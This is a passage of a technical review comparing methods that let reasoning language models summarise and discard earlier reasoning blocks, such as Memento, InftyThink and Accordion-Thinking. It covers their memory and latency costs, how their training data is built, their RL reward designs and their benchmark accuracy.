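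Kontonis and colleagues tested Memento with Qwen3-8B on one B200, an Nvidia GPU with 192 GB of memory. They sent it 240 requests, eight copies of each AIME 2024 problem, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. Ordinary vLLM produced 2,447 tokens per second, and its throughput levelled off once caches had filled the memory. Memento produced 4,290 tokens per second, or 1.75 times as many.

The batch of 240 requests took 693 seconds with Memento and 1,096 seconds without it, so Memento was 1.58 times as fast. This ratio is more useful to someone waiting for answers than the ratio of tokens generated per second. It is lower because Memento wrote about 11% more tokens, calculated by multiplying the rates by the times.

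Both ratios are well below the threefold gain in finished answers from the idealised calculation. Deleting and copying cache entries takes time, and towards the end of a batch only a few long answers are still running, so the freed memory goes unused. The test does not measure these effects separately.

### The cost of losing prefix caching

Memento's vLLM extension has to switch off prefix caching, because requests cannot safely share a cache when the software moves and deletes entries for one request while other requests depend on them.

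For short mathematics problems the loss is small. Processing eight copies of a 200-token question instead of one adds 1,400 tokens in total, while the model writes roughly 12,000 tokens for each answer.

Many commercial systems, however, begin every conversation with the same long instructions. For Qwen3-8B, instructions of 10,000 tokens take up about 1.5 GB of cache. Prefix caching lets all requests share one copy, but without it each request needs its own. Summarising the chain in the worked example saves only about 1.15 GB at its peak, so a system that gave up prefix caching to use Memento could need more memory in total.

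In a long conversation, a server normally reuses the cache from earlier turns when the user sends a new message. Kontonis and colleagues say their software cannot yet do this reliably once it has deleted blocks, so it may have to process the earlier text again. They did not test dialogue or agents.

Systems that rebuild their context from text can still use prefix caching, since each round is an ordinary request with a new prompt. When the model keeps all its summaries, the server can reuse the cached computation for the question and older summaries and process only the newest summary.

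### Throughput with limited memory

Yang and colleagues tested Accordion-Thinking on a single GPU with an artificial memory limit. They ran the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 and 2025 with 30 requests at a time.

| Memory limit | Full context | Folded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 1,083 tokens/s | 3,182 tokens/s | 2.9 |
| 48 GB | 1,483 tokens/s | 5,888 tokens/s | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a threefold gain at 48 GB, but the measurements in its table show a 4.0-fold gain. The threefold figure fits the 24 GB test.

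The advantage surprisingly grows with more memory, though extra room should help the model with the larger cache most. Part of the reason may be that there were only 30 requests. Qwen3-4B uses as much cache per token as Qwen3-8B, so 30 folded answers need about 25 GB even if they all peak together. They all fit alongside the 8 GB of weights at 48 GB, but not at 24 GB. Thirty full-context answers could need 54 GB, which is too much for either limit. That would explain why folding benefited so much from the larger limit, but not why full-context throughput rose by only 37% when the room for caches more than doubled.

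The comparison is between two separately trained models and counts tokens instead of finished answers. If the folded model wrote about 9% more per answer here, as it did on GPQA-Diamond, its advantage in finished answers would be about 2.7-fold at 24 GB and 3.6-fold at 48 GB.

In a separate test without vLLM, Yang and colleagues measured how long each token took to generate as an answer grew. This time kept rising with full context, but with folding it rose during each step and dropped when the step ended.

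### Waiting time

For users, the most direct measure is latency, the time from sending a question to receiving the complete answer. In their tests of InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues compared two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after supervised fine-tuning and before RL, one that reasoned with full context and one that kept its latest summary.

| Test | Latency, full context | Latency, summarised |
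|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.7 s | 34.8 s |
| AIME 2024 | 159.0 s | 103.0 s |
| AIME 2025 | 134.3 s | 98.1 s |
| GPQA-Diamond | 101.8 s | 74.3 s |
| Average | 111.0 s | 77.6 s |

The summarised version was 30% faster on average even though it wrote 18% more tokens, 14,240 per answer against 12,100. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average time per answer fell by 42%, from 320.7 to 186.3 seconds, although the model wrote 7% more tokens. Summarising also reduced the number of extremely slow answers. Rewarding the model during RL for using fewer rounds reduced the time further.

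These times come from a heavily loaded machine. Its eight GPUs handled up to 1,024 requests at once, or 128 each, so reading the caches probably took up much of the time in each step. The results fit the estimate that summarising helps most when many requests run together. They do not show that a single user on an idle GPU would get an answer sooner.

The results for the original InftyThink are less consistent. Yan and colleagues report lower average times across three tests for all five base models they trained, but two of the models were slower on AIME 2024. The time per answer rose from 4.15 to 4.66 seconds for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 10.01 to 12.99 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B. Longer answers alone do not explain this, because the time for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 11.30 to 7.11 seconds even though it wrote a third more tokens. The times are far too short for one model to write such long answers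 one token at a time, so they are probably the running time of a whole batch divided by the number of answers. They would then measure throughput rather than the wait for an answer.

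## Teaching the format from rewritten reasoning traces

To teach a model to write summaries and continue from them, researchers begin with SFT on texts in which blocks and summaries alternate. Few such texts existed, but developers had published hundreds of thousands of long solutions by open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The three main projects cut these solutions into blocks and had another language model add the summaries.

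| | InftyThink | Accordion-Thinking | Memento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 220,000 mathematics traces | 10,000 mathematics traces | 228,000 traces in mathematics, science and code |
| Where to cut | Sentence ends, at most 4,000 tokens per block | DeepSeek-V3.2 decides | Scored sentence boundaries, then an optimisation |
| Summary writer | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 models, with a judge |
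| Result | 333,000 training examples | 3,900 traces, or 14,653 examples | 228,000 annotated traces, called OpenMementos |

### Where to cut

InftyThink has the simplest rule for dividing traces. A program splits each trace at the ends of sentences and paragraphs, then adds the pieces to a block until the next one would take it past 4,000 tokens. Just over half of the traces are shorter than that and stay whole, so 220,000 traces yield only 333,000 examples. About 113,000 examples, or a third, end in a summary, and the rest end in a final answer.

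This rule can still cut in the middle of a calculation. Yang and colleagues instead gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the question and the complete response, and asked it to insert summaries at logical breaks without changing the original text. They then discarded any result that failed one of four checks:

- Tags correctly enclose every summary and the reasoning as a whole.
- The trace has between two and six steps.
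- No block is longer than 6,144 tokens.
- Every summary has at least 100 tokens.

Only 39% of the rewritten traces passed.

Kontonis and colleagues also tried having a strong model divide whole traces, but it did badly. It had to find natural breaks and keep the blocks similar in size while considering every possible division at once. They therefore gave the language model a smaller task and left the rest to an algorithm.

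First, a program splits the trace into sentences, keeping code and multi-line formulas intact and joining fragments that belong together. This leaves an average of 187 sentences per trace. A GPT-5 model then scores each boundary between sentences from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction). In one geometry trace, a boundary where the reasoning turns to a possible error in interpretation scores 3, and boundaries inside a calculation score 0.

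The algorithm then chooses the number of blocks K and the cuts that maximise

**(1/K) × Σ s_b − λ × σ/μ**

where s_b is the score of each chosen boundary, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths in tokens, and λ is 0.5. Every block must have at least 200 tokens. The first term rewards cuts at strong boundaries, and the second penalises uneven blocks.

Suppose a 6,000-token trace has two boundaries that each score 3, but cutting there would give blocks of 5,000, 600 and 400 tokens. The first term is 6/3 = 2, and σ/μ is about 1.06, so the total is 1.47. Two boundaries that each score 2.5 and give three equal blocks total 5/3 = 1.67, so the algorithm selects them instead. Without the penalty, it would select the first pair, and the 5,000-token block would cause a high memory peak.

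### Writing the summaries

InftyThink uses a short prompt to have Llama list the key steps and important intermediate conclusions. In the original version, Llama receives all the reasoning up to the cut, which the trained model will not have. A later training summary can therefore include a fact from the first block that the first summary left out, and the model learns to state facts that are missing from its input. Yan and colleagues corrected this in InftyThink+ by giving the summariser only the previous summary and the current block.

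Yang and colleagues tested how much the summarising instructions matter. Their lax prompt asks for a precise summary of each step. The strict prompt asks for every new variable, assumption, derivation and result, and requires the joined summaries to form a complete solution. They trained models on data from each prompt, with and without the filters, and then had the models reason with blocks discarded. The strict prompt was clearly better, and the filters helped with either prompt. Models trained on the lax data often wrote summaries such as "I calculated the result", which contain nothing the next block can use.

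For OpenMementos, a GPT-5 model writes the summaries in terse notation, and a second GPT-5 call acts as a judge, scoring each one out of ten. The judge gives up to three points for exact formulas, two for numerical values and two for naming the methods. The remaining points are for the results of checks, accuracy and putting findings first. If a summary scores below 8, the judge lists what is missing and the first model revises it. Only 28% of summaries reached 8 on the first attempt, and 92% did after feedback.

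One example block comes from a problem about two basketball teams in a play-off series. It has 876 tokens and sets up the probability that each team has three wins after six games.

| | First summary (5/10) | Revised summary (8/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three wins each after six games | f(6,3,3), where f(n,a,b) is the probability that A has a wins and B has b after n games |
| Home advantage | Home team alternates and wins with probability 0.6 | The same, with A at home in odd-numbered games |
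| Starting value | Missing | f(0,0,0) = 1 |
| Method | Proposes dynamic programming and considers listing all sequences | When A is at home, f(n,a,b) = 0.6 f(n−1,a−1,b) + 0.4 f(n−1,a,b−1); when B is at home, swap 0.6 and 0.4 |

The first summary names a method but omits the equation. With the revised summary, the model can go straight to the calculation, which gives about 0.32.

The 92% pass rate somewhat overstates the summaries' quality, because the same judge was used both to identify what the summariser should add and to grade the result. Kontonis and colleagues also used GPT-5.5, which took no part in making the data, to grade summaries from 120 problems. Revision raised the average from 5.04 to 7.47, a large improvement but still below the pass mark of 8. The original judge's average after revision, on a larger set of blocks, was 8.62.

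It is less clear that better summaries lead to a better model. The open-weight models Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7.46 and 6.68 with GPT-5.5 on their first attempts. Kontonis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces with summaries from each source. On all four tests, the models trained on Kimi and DeepSeek summaries did about as well as the one trained on GPT-5 summaries, or slightly better. The researchers did not train a model on the unrevised GPT-5 summaries, so they have not shown that revision improves accuracy.

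Yan and colleagues similarly replaced InftyThink's 70-billion-parameter summariser with much smaller ones. A model trained on data from a 1.5-billion-parameter summariser scored about the same on MATH-500, 2.5 points lower on AIME 2024 and 3.2 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. The small summariser took 0.2 GPU hours per thousand samples instead of 6.4. Together with Yang and colleagues' test, this suggests that clear instructions about content matter more than a very capable summariser.

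All three projects nevertheless depend on another model. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, from November 2026, derives the training signal from the reasoning model itself. That model stays fixed while a separate summariser learns:

1. The reasoning model works on a question for 4,096 tokens, and the researchers sample several continuations.
2. The summariser condenses the text, apart from a short passage at the end that stays as it was.
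3. The reasoning model reads the condensed version and assigns a probability to each token of the same continuations. The summariser gets a lower reward the more these probabilities fall.

Under this scoring, the best strategy was often to copy the end of the text. The researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens that the ending alone does not predict well. In mathematics, training used about 2,500 questions for each reasoning model, without their correct answers. When the model could write up to 32,000 tokens, the trained summariser outperformed full-context reasoning in all nine test settings, by up to 7.7 points.

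### From annotated traces to training

InftyThink turns each annotated trace into one example per block. Each example follows the layout of one round of the loop, so it matches the context the model will get when the software rebuilds it from text. Yang and colleagues divide their traces in a similar way, then mix the resulting 14,653 examples with about 46,000 ordinary traces.

Memento keeps each trace as one continuous text and trains in two stages. Each stage makes five passes over the same 31,000 traces from OpenMementos.

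1. **Full attention.** The model learns to write blocks, markers and summaries while all earlier text stays visible.
2. **Memento attention.** A mask hides each block from all tokens that come after its summary. The model now has to continue from the summaries alone.

As with in-place eviction, the summary's own tokens can still attend to the block in the second stage.

Kontonis and colleagues tested training sequences with fewer stages on Qwen2.5-7B, which was not yet a reasoning model. Training it directly on OpenMementos, with or without the mask, gave much worse results than training it on ordinary reasoning traces. Training on ordinary traces before OpenMementos solved this problem. The model scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 after the ordinary traces and 44.7% after the full-attention stage. Adding the masked stage and discarding the blocks reduced this to 32.7%, although the complete sequence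 had the best GPQA-Diamond score of the five versions, at 45.5%.

The test supports teaching a model to reason before teaching it to summarise. It does not show whether a model that can already reason needs the full-attention stage, because none of the five versions went straight from ordinary traces to masked training. The larger Memento models all started as reasoning models, so that missing comparison is the most relevant one for them.

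### Accuracy after imitation

InftyThink's models did better than the same base models trained on the original, uncut traces. The average in the table counts every problem equally and includes AIME 2024.

| Base model | MATH-500, full context → summarised | GPQA-Diamond, full context → summarised | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 75.2% → 79.6% | 26.5% → 35.9% | 5.9 points |
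| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.5% → 91.3% | 43.9% → 53.0% | 4.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1% → 82.3% | 41.4% → 47.5% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9% → 93.1% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.2% → 95.8% | 63.5% → 68.2% | 1.2 points |

The larger number of training examples does not explain the gains. The examples contain the same reasoning, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did equally well when Yan and colleagues cut its data back to 220,000 examples.

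Part of InftyThink's advantage comes from the length limit on the full-context baseline. The paper gives this limit as 32,768 tokens, but the smallest model's baseline scores match those it got with a limit of 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, it failed to finish 32% of its AIME attempts. At 32,000, it scored 77.8% on MATH-500, 18.8% on AIME 2024 and 28.3% on GPQA-Diamond, which narrows InftyThink's lead to 1.8, 7.3 and 7.6 points.

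The two models that gained most also have original context windows of only 4,000 tokens. Full-context reasoning far exceeds that limit, while InftyThink keeps each round short. When Yan and colleagues used a standard technique to stretch the 7-billion-parameter model's window to 32,000 tokens, it scored 30.6% on AIME 2024, still well below InftyThink's 44.0%. The smaller gains in larger models may therefore be due as much to their longer windows as to their size.

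Yang and colleagues instead compared each trained model with and without folding. Across five mathematics tests, folding reduced average accuracy from 48.5% to 45.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 47.5% to 42.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base. They had extended the 7-billion-parameter model's context window to 32,768 tokens before training, so full-context reasoning was a stronger baseline than in InftyThink's main comparison. They had also trained both models on far more ordinary traces than folded ones.

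Memento's comparison is harder still, because its models start as finished reasoning models. Averaged over five groups of tests, its Qwen3-8B scored 6.3 points lower than the original model, and its Qwen3-32B scored 3.5 points lower. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that larger models manage compressed context better, though this conclusion rests on two sizes from one model family.

### Separating the two costs

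Further fine-tuning can itself make a strong reasoning model worse, since it teaches the model to imitate solutions that may be no better than its own. Memento's controls, trained on the same source texts without blocks or summaries, give an estimate of this effect. The difference between the original model and the control is the cost of further fine-tuning. The difference between the control and Memento is the cost of learning the format and discarding the blocks. These are averages over the same five groups of tests:

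| Model | Original | Control | Memento | Cost of fine-tuning | Cost of format and discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.9% | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 65.4% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 4.8 | 0.6 |

About half of the loss in the two Qwen models, and most of it in Olmo, is unrelated to summaries. Olmo may lose little from discarding because most of its layers are designed to attend only to nearby text.

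The averages combine tests with very different results. The Memento version of Qwen3-8B scored 7.4 points lower than its control on AIME 2026 but slightly higher on MATH-500, where solutions are shorter and the model loses fewer blocks.

The separation is not perfect, because Kontonis and colleagues matched the number of training examples but trained Memento's models in two stages. If the controls had only one stage, some of the drop in the last column may also come from extra fine-tuning. Testing a model that had learned the format but kept all its blocks would show how much of the drop is due to discarding alone.

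### A format that helps until the blocks are deleted

*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, from July 2026, measures the effects of the format and the deletion separately. It takes a million mathematics traces and cuts them into blocks wherever a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hmm" appears. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then reduces each block to its most important conclusion. The first training stage leaves everything visible and the second masks finished blocks, as in Memento.

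The format improved accuracy when nothing was deleted. Llama-Nemotron-8B averaged 73.6% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 71.0% after training on the same traces without the format. A version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 63.6% to 68.7%. The conclusions may account for only part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced every word of the conclusions with a blank token, Llama-Nemotron-8B still averaged 72.2%, keeping nearly half of its gain.

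Deleting the blocks more than cancelled the benefit. Llama-Nemotron-8B's average across seven tests fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, or 6.4 points, which the paper reports as a relative loss of 8.76%. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 63.3% to 46.7%. All the AIME scores correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests one attempt per problem, so the size of that drop is very uncertain and the average is better evidence of a loss.

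The paper attributes the problem to cuts in the middle of a step and summaries that miss the real conclusion. Both explanations are plausible. A model often writes "Wait" when it is about to question what it has just written, so a cut there can keep a doubtful conclusion and delete the reasoning needed to check it. Length is probably not the main problem, because the conclusions are about 15% as long as their blocks, close to the 17% in OpenMementos. But the prompt specifies one main finding, whereas Memento's specifies everything that later steps might need.

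### Less consistent, but still capable

The lower scores could mean that a summarising model can no longer solve certain problems, or that it still solves them but less often. To find out, Kontonis and colleagues had the original and Memento versions of three models each make 64 attempts at every AIME problem from 2024 to 2026. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct, a measure called pass@64.

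Across the three models and three years, the original models solved 249 of 270 problems and the Memento versions solved 242. The average difference was 2.6 percentage points, or less than one problem per test. The two versions also solved nearly the same problems. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy fell from 66.8% to 57.3% with Memento, but the Memento version solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, while the original solved 26.

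Occasional bad summaries would produce this pattern. Suppose an answer needs nine summaries, and each has a 2% chance of leaving out something essential. About 17% of attempts would then fail for that reason, but the model would almost certainly succeed in at least one of 64 attempts at a problem it could otherwise solve.

Pass@64 is a lenient measure, though, because a problem solved once counts as much as one solved every time. Majority voting, which scores only the model's most common answer across several attempts, is stricter. On AIME 2026, all three Memento models matched the original models' single-attempt accuracy by voting over two or three attempts.

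The result for two attempts is odd because, if the program breaks ties at random, a vote between two answers has the same expected accuracy as a single attempt. A vote of two could help if attempts that ended without an answer were left out. The result for three is easier to interpret and suggests that the correct answer is often still the model's most common one, even when a single attempt misses it.

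Voting is not a practical way to close the gap, since three attempts take about three times as much compute and the original models would benefit from voting too. Kontonis and colleagues did not report pass@64 for the controls, so the evidence does not show whether discarding causes all of the inconsistency. It does suggest that the Memento models need to produce successful attempts more often, which RL is suited to teaching, rather than learn new skills.

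## Reinforcement learning on summarised reasoning

SFT teaches a model to write summaries that resemble those in its training texts, but it doesn't test whether the model can solve the problem from them. In RL, the model writes its own summaries, continues from them and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. If a summary leaves out something essential, the model is therefore less likely to receive the reward. Learning from this reward is difficult because it comes only at the end, often several blocks after the summary that decided the outcome.

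### One reward for every block

In InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues deal with this by giving every block and summary in an attempt the same credit. They use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method that compares several attempts at the same problem:

1. The model makes eight attempts of up to φ rounds each, where φ is 5 in the main experiments.
2. A program checks the final answer. The task reward, R_task, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
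3. An optional efficiency reward falls as the number of rounds n rises: **R_eff = 1 − ((n − 1)/φ)²**.
4. The attempt's total reward is **R = R_task × R_eff**, or just R_task if the efficiency reward is switched off.
5. The attempt's advantage is **A = (R − μ)/σ**, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
6. Training makes every token the model wrote in the attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a limit on how much one update can change.

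Here is the calculation for a group of four attempts:

| Attempt | Rounds | Answer | Task reward | Advantage | Reward with efficiency | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Correct | 1 | +1.00 | 0.96 | +1.35 |
| B | 4 | Correct | 1 | +1.00 | 0.64 | +0.58 |
| C | 3 | Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| D | 5 | Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

With the task reward alone, μ and σ are both 0.5. With the efficiency reward, μ is 0.4 and σ is about 0.42, so the quicker correct attempt gets more than twice the advantage of the slower one.

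Training reinforces all three summaries in Attempt B equally, even if one was vague and the model managed without it. The first summary in Attempt C might be excellent, but training still makes it less likely because the model made a mistake later. The credit given to any single summary is therefore unreliable. The method works by averaging over many attempts, because useful summaries appear more often in successful ones.

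Each summary appears twice in the training data, once at the end of a round and again at the start of the next. Yan and colleagues leave the second copy out of the update, so the model learns to write the summary but not to repeat it. Their appendix gives a slightly different formula, which takes μ and σ over rounds instead of attempts, so a failed attempt of five rounds counts five times. When the efficiency reward is included, this lowers the mean in the example from 0.40 to 0.32.

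In Accordion-Thinking, Yang and colleagues share credit in the same way, but their advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if its answer is correct and it passes the format checks they used to filter their training data. In Memento, an attempt is one continuous text, so a single reward for the answer also covers all its blocks.

### Practising with deleted blocks

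Yang and colleagues trained copies of the same fine-tuned model in three ways to test whether a model needs training with its blocks deleted. In full-context RL, all the earlier text stays visible. In summarised RL, the software deletes each block once its summary is complete. In mixed RL, every training step includes both kinds of attempt. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

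| Training | Blocks deleted during the test? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | No | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| SFT only | Yes | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Full-context RL | No | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| Full-context RL | Yes | 50.3% | 49.2% |
| Summarised RL | Yes | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixed RL | Yes | 52.8% | 52.1% |

After full-context RL, deleting the blocks still lowers the models' scores by 1.9 and 2.8 points. Models trained with deleted blocks do as well as the full-context models, and the differences of up to 0.6 points are too small to count as an improvement.

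However, most of the gain from RL doesn't depend on that practice. With its blocks deleted, the 7B model scores 45.7% after SFT, 50.3% after full-context RL and 52.7% after summarised RL. Full-context RL, which never deletes a block, therefore achieves about two thirds of the improvement, and the share is similar for the 4B model. A model that reasons better in general may depend less on its summaries, because it can redo a lost step correctly.

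The paper puts more emphasis on how the gap closes during mixed RL. For the 7B model, the average reward at the start of training is about 27 points lower with deleted blocks than with full context. For the 4B model, it is about 42 points lower. The two reward curves then converge. Yang and colleagues interpret the starting gap as severe information loss that the model learns to avoid.

But at that stage, deleting blocks lowered the same models' benchmark accuracy by only 2.8 and 4.9 points. The training reward also depends on format, so an attempt with a correct answer gets no reward if, for example, it has the wrong number of steps or a summary of under 100 tokens. Much of the starting gap probably comes from attempts that failed these checks, and the model could close that part by learning the format.

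The benchmark scores are better evidence that the gap closes. After mixed RL, the 7B model scores 52.8% both with its blocks deleted and with full context. The paper's appendix makes the same comparison for the 4B model, but its row for deleted blocks repeats the 7B model's scores. The correct average for the 4B model is 52.1%, as reported in the main results.

The models were trained only on mathematics, but the result also holds for science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the 7B model scores 42.2% after full-context RL and 43.1% after summarised RL. The 4B model scores 43.0% and 42.8%.

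### More room to reason

Yan and colleagues report a larger advantage for summarised reasoning. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 1,000 steps and Qwen3-4B-Base for 500, all on mathematics problems. These are the results with the task reward alone:

| Model | Reasoning | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
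| 1.5B | Full context | SFT | 86.2% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| 1.5B | Full context | SFT + RL | 89.6% | 38.8% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 47.3% |
| 1.5B | Summarised | SFT | 86.5% | 29.5% | 27.9% | 32.3% | 44.1% |
| 1.5B | Summarised | SFT + RL | 91.6% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 37.5% | 54.0% |
| 4B | Full context | SFT | 92.0% | 44.1% | 33.7% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| 4B | Full context | SFT + RL | 92.9% | 50.3% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 57.1% |
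| 4B | Summarised | SFT | 92.0% | 43.7% | 34.4% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| 4B | Summarised | SFT + RL | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.5% | 49.0% | 58.7% |

For the 1.5B model, RL adds 21 points on AIME 2024 with summarised reasoning and 12 with full context. After RL, the summarised version scores an average of 6.7 points higher than the full-context version. For the 4B model, the difference is only 1.6 points.

The summarised model had a higher token limit than the full-context model. In the tests, the full-context model could write up to 32,000 tokens, while the summarised model could write up to 8,000 in each of ten rounds, or 80,000 in total. During training, the limits were about 31,000 tokens for the full-context model and about 51,000 for the summarised model. After RL, the 1.5B summarised model also wrote more than the full-context model, using 23,400 tokens per answer against 18,300 on AIME 2024,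 and 24,300 against 15,500 on GPQA-Diamond.

The results therefore don't show that summarised reasoning is more accurate than full-context reasoning of the same length, since some of the lead may come from reasoning for longer. This matters less to someone choosing between the systems, because room for longer reasoning is one of the main reasons to summarise, and the summarised model was also faster. It took an average of 103 seconds per AIME 2024 answer on the heavily loaded test machine, compared with 175 seconds for the full-context model.

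RL also helps the model use additional rounds. Before RL, accuracy on AIME levels off after the first few rounds, but after RL it keeps rising. The model also seems to get better at summarising, since it gains more than before from choosing its own cut points and comes to do better with its own summaries than with another model's.

Yan and colleagues also varied the limit on rounds during training. With limits of 3, 5 and 10, the 1.5B model used about 2, 3 and 5–6 rounds respectively. Accuracy on the AIME tests was generally better with higher limits, but the training reward was highest with a limit of 3. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because credit is harder to assign in long attempts. The reward curve may also average over rounds, as the appendix's formula does, in which case long failed attempts would pull it down even if the model solved just as many problems.

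RL also improved performance outside mathematics. On two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, it raised the summarised 1.5B model's average from 54.2% to 61.8% and the full-context model's from 52.6% to 55.3%.

Shorter contexts also speed up training, because the model has to generate many attempts. A training step took about 225 seconds with summarised reasoning. With full context, the paper gives 300 seconds in one place and 325 in another.

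### Rewarding fewer rounds

With the task reward alone, the model has no reason to stop early as long as more reasoning might help. The efficiency reward gives it one. This table shows what happened after RL, averaged over the same four tests:

| Model | Reasoning and reward | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Full context, task reward | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 s |
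| 1.5B | Summarised, task reward | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 s |
| 1.5B | Summarised, task and efficiency rewards | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 s |
| 4B | Full context, task reward | 57.1% | 13,630 | 535 s |
| 4B | Summarised, task reward | 58.7% | 15,690 | 265 s |
| 4B | Summarised, task and efficiency rewards | 56.7% | 10,320 | 155 s |

The efficiency reward halves the 1.5B model's latency at a cost of 3.4 points. For the 4B model, latency falls by 42% and accuracy by 2.1 points. (The 1.5B model wrote 17,450 tokens per answer on AIME 2025 with this reward. The paper's table prints 7.45K, which doesn't fit its own average.)

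With the efficiency reward, the 1.5B model cut its answers on GPQA-Diamond from 24,300 tokens to 8,700 and lost only two points, so most of the extra reasoning there had achieved little. The model is still more accurate than the full-context model and takes a third of the time. But the full-context model was never trained with a reward for shorter answers, so some of the difference in speed may come from that reward rather than from summarising.

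The shape of the efficiency reward turned out to matter. Yan and colleagues tried two alternatives, a linear one, 1 − x, and a logarithmic one, 1 − log₂(1 + x), where x is (n − 1)/φ. With a limit of five rounds, a correct answer earns:

| Rounds | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
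| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Training with the quadratic reward was stable. With the linear reward, accuracy on all three mathematics tests collapsed towards the end of training. With the logarithmic reward, accuracy clearly declined on both AIME tests. The number of rounds the model used fell much faster with these two rewards than with the quadratic reward.

Multiplying the two rewards is supposed to prevent this, because a wrong answer earns nothing however quickly the model gives it. But the model can still gain by trading accuracy for speed. Suppose it solves 60% of problems with two rounds and 50% with one. Under the quadratic reward, it earns an average of 0.58 with two rounds and 0.50 with one, so it should continue. Under the linear reward, two rounds earn only 0.48, so it does better by stopping after one.

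Comparing attempts within a group can have a similar effect. If three attempts succeed in one round and a fourth succeeds in five, their quadratic rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.36. The fourth attempt then has an advantage of −1.73, and training makes it less likely even though its answer was correct. The designer may want this on easy problems, but the model could also learn to use fewer rounds on harder ones.

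Kontonis and colleagues also tried an explicit efficiency reward for Memento in early experiments and found training less stable. Their main RL run rewards only correct answers.

### Longer blocks and the cap

Memento's RL run started from the Qwen3-8B model that had already learned to summarise through SFT. Kontonis and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 mathematics prompts, with eight attempts at each. The serving software deleted blocks during the attempts, and a matching mask hid them during the updates, so the model trained under the conditions it would later run in. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the answers from becoming very short.

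Memento's shift to fewer, longer blocks during this run makes sense, because the model can still see the detail in its current block and the reward does not depend on memory use. A model that never closed a block would return to full-context reasoning. The cap of 7,000 tokens per block prevents that, but one block of this length still uses about 1.03 GB of cache, roughly 70% of the model's average peak on the mathematics competitions after RL.

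The other two systems show signs of the same tendency. When Yang and colleagues allowed their 4B model fewer steps, it wrote longer steps. Yan and colleagues found that models trained with blocks of up to 8,000 tokens were generally more accurate but slower than those trained with blocks of up to 4,000.

The table compares Memento's accuracy before and after RL with that of the original Qwen3-8B and the control trained without summaries.

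| Test | Original | Control | Memento, SFT | Memento, SFT + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 66.8% | 64.7% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| Eleven mathematics competitions | 54.3% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 49.4% |
| MATH-500 | 90.5% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 57.8% | 55.8% | 62.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.1% | 70.0% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Average | 69.2% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 67.4% |

RL recovers 4.4 of the 6.3 points that the model lost in SFT. The model's accuracy returns to about the control's level on mathematics and is higher than the control's on GPQA-Diamond. It remains below the original model by 4.9 points on the mathematics competitions and 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench. Its 1.5-point lead over the original on GPQA-Diamond is within the margin of error.

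The competition average may also slightly overstate the model's performance. Kontonis and colleagues saved versions of the model throughout the run and selected the one that scored best on AIME 2025, one of the eleven competitions. They did not use AIME 2026 for this choice.

Some of the recovery may come from summarising less. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose by 7.1 points, but average peak memory more than doubled, from 0.56 GB to 1.24 GB. The new peak is equivalent to about 8,400 tokens, so the model probably did most of its reasoning in one long block for many answers. On LiveCodeBench, peak memory nearly doubled but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, so longer blocks can't be the whole explanation.

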